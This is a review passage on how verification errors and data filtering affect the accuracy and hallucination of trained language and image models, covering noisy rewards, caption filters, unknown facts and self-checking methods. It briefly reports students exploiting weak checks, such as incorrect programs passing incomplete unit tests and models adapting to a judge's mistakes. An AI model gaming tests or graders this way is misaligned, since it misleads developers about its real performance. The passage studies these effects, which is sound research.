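With half of the labels wrong, a model trained with any of five alternatives to GRPO still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than one trained on clean labels. One of the five corrects the rewards for a known error rate. Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate, but it also fell short, possibly because it assumes that errors are random.

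Human errors also harmed training. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that had mistakes. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. At this 62% error rate, the losses were similar to or larger than those in the maths experiment.

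### What does a given residual error rate cost?

Errors that survive a model judge are rarely random, since different judges tend to make the same mistakes. They therefore probably do more harm during training than experiments with random noise suggest.

Some systematic errors are harmless, though. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, incorrect programs could pass incomplete unit tests. This raised training rewards by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome depends more on whether the student can find and repeat an error than on how common the error is.

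Zhu and Kang's results are a better guide than results from random flips for a developer who uses generated answers as references. Linear interpolation between their 10% and 100% results gives a loss of about 3 points for a 25% residual error rate, like the Teacher-Answer gate's. A 1% rate would probably lower scores too little to measure on most benchmarks. For long traces in supervised fine-tuning, Toshniwal and colleagues' results suggest a smaller loss, at least when each question has many solutions.

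Both estimates could be too low, because no verifier had accepted the injected errors. Toshniwal and colleagues used solutions that an answer filter had rejected, and Zhu and Kang removed any label that matched a correct answer. Errors that a judge accepts may be more convincing, and so more likely to match mistakes the student already makes. A developer could test this by auditing accepted annotations, collecting the wrong ones, and measuring the effect of increasing their share of the training data.

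A judge that scores the student's attempts during training needs to be more accurate than one that filters a fixed dataset, because the student can adapt to the judge's mistakes. In another study in the survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the student worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The Teacher-Answer gate helped when it was used to choose which annotations to keep, even though only about 76% of its verdicts were correct.

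## Does verified data make models hallucinate less?

A model can get more answers right and still make more false statements. In the earlier medical experiment, the student's exam accuracy rose, but so did the share of false steps in its explanations. Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right, and reliability is how rarely it asserts something false. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another declines 35 of them and gets 55 right and 10 wrong. The first is more accurate but makes four times as many false statements.

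Counting only false statements can mislead too. A model that describes every photo as "a scene" never hallucinates, so a useful test also has to measure how much true information the model gives.

### Filtering captions with object detectors

Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025), in *OVFact*, built a caption filter that measures both. It needs no human labels and works in four steps:

1. **List the objects.** A language model extracts every visible object in the caption with its attributes, such as "red blanket". These phrases form the set C.
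2. **Look for them.** An object detector searches the image for each phrase. A segmentation model, which labels regions such as sky or water, does the same. Phrases that either tool finds form the set G.
3. **Look for omissions.** The tools search the image for 2,792 common concepts. Those they find form the set R.
4. **Score the caption.** Precision is the share of phrases found in the image. For recall, a program takes each concept in R, finds the most similar phrase in the caption, and averages these similarities.

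With sᵢⱼ as the similarity between phrase i and concept j, the scores are

Precision = |G| / |C|

Recall = (1/|R|) Σⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

If a caption of the car park photo names ten objects and the tools find eight of them, its precision is 0.8. With a recall of 0.6, its F1 score is about 0.69.

On two sets of human-written captions, the tools found only 72% and 79% of the objects that the researchers had marked, so they would have wrongly counted the rest as hallucinations. When people judged which of two captions hallucinated less, the precision score matched their choice 72% of the time, compared with 49% for an older measure called ALOHa. The published percentages fit 72 comparisons, which gives the 72% match rate a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 81%.

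Wysoczańska and colleagues ranked the roughly 100,000 long GPT-4V captions in ShareGPT4V by F1 score. When they fine-tuned PaliGemma 2, a 3-billion-parameter image model, on the top 40%, its precision was 3 points higher than when they used all the captions, and its recall was almost the same. Filtering by precision alone lowered recall.

Averaged over three training runs, the filtered subsets also beat random subsets of the same size, so the gain didn't come merely from training on less data. Selecting captions by ALOHa or by low perplexity worked about as well as choosing them at random.

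However, the main test used the same tools as the filter, so a student that learns to mention objects the detector recognizes easily will score higher even if it hallucinates just as often. Two other checks reduce this concern. CHAIR scores also showed fewer hallucinated objects, with similar or higher recall, although CHAIR has the miscounting problems described earlier. People preferred captions from a model trained on the top 20% to captions from one trained on the full set in 68.2% of comparisons. They judged overall quality, including detail, so this doesn't show how many false statements the filter prevented.

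### Other tests of filtered data

Student models trained on HalluciDoctor's cleaned descriptions also hallucinated less than those trained on the original descriptions, and the number of examples was the same in both cases. Other comparisons control less well for the amount of data.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes training a model to prefer whichever of two captions has the lower CHAIR score. A filter removed pairs with equal scores, which made up nearly 90% of the data. For one model, filtering improved results on two hallucination tests but made them slightly worse on a third under one setting. The model's captions also mentioned fewer of the objects in the images. The filter removes pairs that teach no preference, whether or not their captions are true.

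For text, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared training on checked and unchecked answers to the same 3,468 prompts. They had Qwen3-4B-Base, a model not yet trained to follow instructions, answer the factual prompts. They trained one version of the model on these answers unchecked and another on answers that GPT-4o-mini had checked claim by claim against Wikipedia and rewritten using only the supported claims.

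The researchers then had each trained model write 500 biographies, split them into claims, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Training on checked answers raised the share of supported claims from 34.0% to 37.8%. On a second test covering a wider range of subjects, the share rose from 73.0% to 79.2%. But the biographies contained about half as many supported claims as before (2,453 instead of 5,066), because removing claims had made the training answers shorter. Starting from longer drafts raised the share in biographies to 42.3%, which still left more than half of the claims unsupported.

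### True facts that the student doesn't know

Verification may not be enough to reduce hallucination, because a true annotation can contain a fact the student model hasn't learned. Suppose a training answer correctly names the town where an obscure poet was born, but the student hasn't learned this fact. The verifier accepts the answer, and training on it may teach the student to name a plausible town whenever someone asks about an obscure poet. A verifier can't detect this problem by checking whether the annotation is true, because the problem depends on what the student has already learned.

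In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with short factual questions. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, using ten prompts, and classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The training answers were correct, so a perfect verifier would have kept all of them.

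The damage from training on facts the model didn't already know depended on how long it was trained. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of these unknown facts, and removing them made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and they did a lot of harm. When a model was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on questions about facts it had previously known well fell from 95.6% at the earlier point to 55.8% at the later one.

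The researchers summarized the pattern with a linear formula:

Accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and u is the same ratio for unknown examples. Learning an unknown example therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it.

The best training facts were ones the model only sometimes got right. Training on them gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. A filter for familiarity can therefore also be too strict.

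Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" made the model much more reliable. When half the facts in the training set were unknown, a model trained on the original labels answered every question and got 43.0% right. A model trained on the new labels answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

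### Bad habits or overwritten facts?

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers it has no basis for. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later repeated the setup with newer open models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, and their results point to a different cause. As a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned 8,000 new facts, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. When they trained it only on known facts, its accuracy stayed stable.

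The researchers then taught the model invented facts about entities with either realistic names or random codes. After learning that the fictional city "Bergadena" is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning up to a million facts about random codes caused almost no such errors. New facts therefore seem to interfere with stored facts about similar things, since a general habit of answering without knowledge should have caused similar harm with the codes. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites related evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

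If interference is the cause, changing the training method may help more than filtering. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, accuracy fell 1.7 points from its peak with the penalty, compared with 7.4 without it.

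But these tests covered only facts the model had known before, so they can't show whether training also makes a model guess more about things it never knew. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment by Kang and colleagues in which models answered unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar examples were answered in their training data. That supports the habit explanation, though both effects could occur together.

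### Filtering for what the student knows

Becker and colleagues also tried removing facts the student couldn't recall. They started with human-written answers and had GPT-5-mini write five questions about each factual claim. The student answered each question twice. They kept a claim if at least two questions got a matching answer and no more than two got a contradictory one. This retained 79.4% of the claims that required factual knowledge.

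The table shows the results for the 500 biographies. The numbers of unsupported claims follow from the published counts and percentages.

| Training answers | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 5,061 | About 9,000 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Student's longer drafts, checked against Wikipedia | 3,663 | About 5,000 | 42.3% | 6 |
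| Human answers, limited to what the student recalls | 2,561 | About 2,000 | 56.2% | 252 |

The student trained on recall-filtered data made 78% fewer unsupported claims than the one trained on the original answers, but also 49% fewer supported ones. It refused half of the requests, mostly those about people the other student had hallucinated about. Its FActScore, the average share of supported claims per response, was 76.4, compared with 39.9 for the student trained on data checked against Wikipedia. Most of that gap arises because a refusal counts as fully supported.

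The last two rows aren't a clean comparison of recall with evidence because their source answers and rewriting models also differ. The student had also written every claim that the Wikipedia check approved, so it probably knew many of them. In a separate test that varied only the share of known claims, unknown claims again increased hallucination.

Filtering training data for familiarity can also make a model less useful. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B answer each training prompt several times. They rated an example as familiar if these answers agreed with one another and with the training answer. Their full method, NOVA, combines this rating with a quality score and keeps the top 5% of examples.

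On biographies, NOVA scored 50.5 on FActScore, compared with 41.9 for training on the whole dataset. Three filters that ignored familiarity scored 46.7 to 47.2 with the same number of examples, so more than half of the gain didn't require a familiarity check. Selecting by familiarity alone gave the best FActScore, 55.6, but scored only 48.6 on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, compared with 64.3 for the whole dataset. The researchers didn't test a random 5% of the data, which would have shown how much of the gain came from training on less data.

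| Study | Measure of hallucination | Was the amount of data equal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (HalluciDoctor) | False objects, relations and attributes per sentence | Same number of examples | Fewer hallucinations |
| Wysoczańska and colleagues | OVFact, CHAIR and human preference | Yes, against random subsets | Higher precision, similar recall |
| *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* | CHAIR and related tests | No | Mostly fewer hallucinations, less coverage |
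| Becker and colleagues, Wikipedia check | Claims checked against evidence | Same prompts, shorter answers | Higher share of supported claims, fewer in total |
| Si and colleagues (NOVA) | Claims checked against evidence | Only against other filters | Higher share of supported claims |

Only *OVFact* includes the most useful control, a random subset of the same size.

Developers can also add data that encourages models to be cautious. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), including data that encourages hedging, refusals and attribution to the given context improved factuality scores without lowering other scores. The report doesn't give separate results for each type.

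### Teaching a model to check its own answers

Developers can train the student to notice what it doesn't know instead of filtering those facts out of its training data. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called VeriFY. To build a training trace, the student first answers a trivia question. A larger model writes a related question, which the student answers without seeing its first answer. The student then answers the original question again, this time with the related question and its answer in view. If a judge model finds that the first and last answers disagree, the trace ends with the student declining to answer.

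The researchers kept a trace only if the first answer was right and the two answers agreed, or if the first was wrong and the two disagreed. Many of the remaining traces therefore contain false answers. The researchers masked these answers during training, so the student model received them as input but didn't learn to reproduce them.

The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Knowledge probing is a simpler method that trains a model to decline questions it previously got wrong.

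| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 22.9% |
| VeriFY, masking up to the last false answer | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |

With masking, VeriFY removed more than half of the wrong answers and only 3% of the right ones. Without masking, the model gave even fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Five of the eight models tested gave the fewest wrong answers without masking, so training on the unmasked false text didn't generally make models assert more falsehoods. Masking mainly made these five less cautious.

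Altinisik and colleagues report 9.7% to 53.3% fewer hallucinations and a loss of 0.4% to 5.7% in recall, the share of answerable questions that the model still answers. Both effects were larger in their TriviaQA results, where wrong answers fell by 32% to 76% with masking and recall was 6% to 15% below a perfect score. On HotpotQA, a harder set of questions not used in training, 44% of the answers Gemma-2-9B gave were still wrong.

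The traces have to suit the model being trained. After training on traces from a Qwen model, Gemma-2-9B declined only 1.5% of TriviaQA questions. A dataset that correctly labels what one model knows can therefore fail to teach another model when to decline.

### Do image models that reason see less accurately?

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-VL models with eight image models that were built on them and trained to reason. The reasoning models did consistently worse on five tests of perception and hallucination. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four.

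The training method seemed to matter. On four of the tests, the original models did best, those trained only with reinforcement learning came second, and those that first had supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces came last. Learning to imitate long traces may therefore do more harm than learning from rewards.

The researchers also built RH-Bench, a set of 500 reasoning and 500 perception questions. Its perception score is the share of correct answers, with GPT-4o grading the open-ended ones. The four 7-billion-parameter models trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 62.0% and wrote about 120 tokens per answer. The two with prior fine-tuning averaged 57.5% and wrote about 175 tokens. The two groups differ in answer length, training data and method, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the gap in scores.

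Rewarding correct answers does little to make a model use the image if it can reach the answer another way. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL models on geometry problems with altered images. They checked the answer's correctness and format, but not the model's claims about the image. The scores are averages over four visual maths benchmarks with unaltered images.

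| Training images | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Correct images | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Images from other problems | 42.5% | 54.2% |

Without seeing the diagrams, the 3B model still made about half of its usual gain, and the 7B model made nearly all of its own. The 0.7-point advantage of mismatched images could easily be noise, but the correct images contributed little to the 7B model's improvement.

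This study shows that an answer reward can reinforce reasoning about a picture the model never saw. It measures accuracy, so it doesn't show that the training increased hallucination. The trained 7B model also still depended on images, since its score fell from 53.5% to 30.7% when the researchers blanked them during the test.

### Answer-only checking or too much reasoning?

Liu and colleagues made models' reasoning longer or shorter by shifting their internal activations, without retraining them. As a model's reasoning got longer, its perception scores usually rose and then fell. The reward was the same at every length, so answer-only checking alone can't explain this pattern.

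But length can't be the whole explanation either. If it were, removing the content of the reasoning entirely should have raised perception scores. When the researchers did this, scores dropped below their normal level, although a model trained to reason may perform badly with an empty trace for other reasons.

The kind of reasoning may matter more than the amount. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) divided one model's traces into ordinary steps and associative ones, which go beyond what is visible. Associative steps had about five times the hallucination rate, and traces with more hallucinations led to answers with more of them. GPT-5 and three human annotators classified the steps, and they may have been more likely to call a step associative if it contained something invented. Making the model less likely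 to use words it linked only weakly to the image reduced hallucinations by 30% on one measure, which suggests that developers can reduce hallucinations without banning long traces.

An experiment with four versions of one model could separate the effect of checking visual claims from the effect of trace length. Two versions would train on traces that passed only an answer check, and two on traces that also passed a check of every visual claim. In each pair, one version would train on short traces and the other on long ones. All four versions would use the same questions and number of examples. Human annotators, rather than the judge that filtered the data, would then measure the share of visual claims that are false and the number of false visual claims per answer.

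If answer-only checking causes the hallucinations, models trained on checked visual claims should hallucinate less than answer-checked models with the same trace length. If length is the cause, both models trained on long traces should hallucinate more than those trained on short ones, whichever check their data passed. If visual checks help more with long traces, that would mean the two causes reinforce each other and developers should spend most of their checking budget on long traces.
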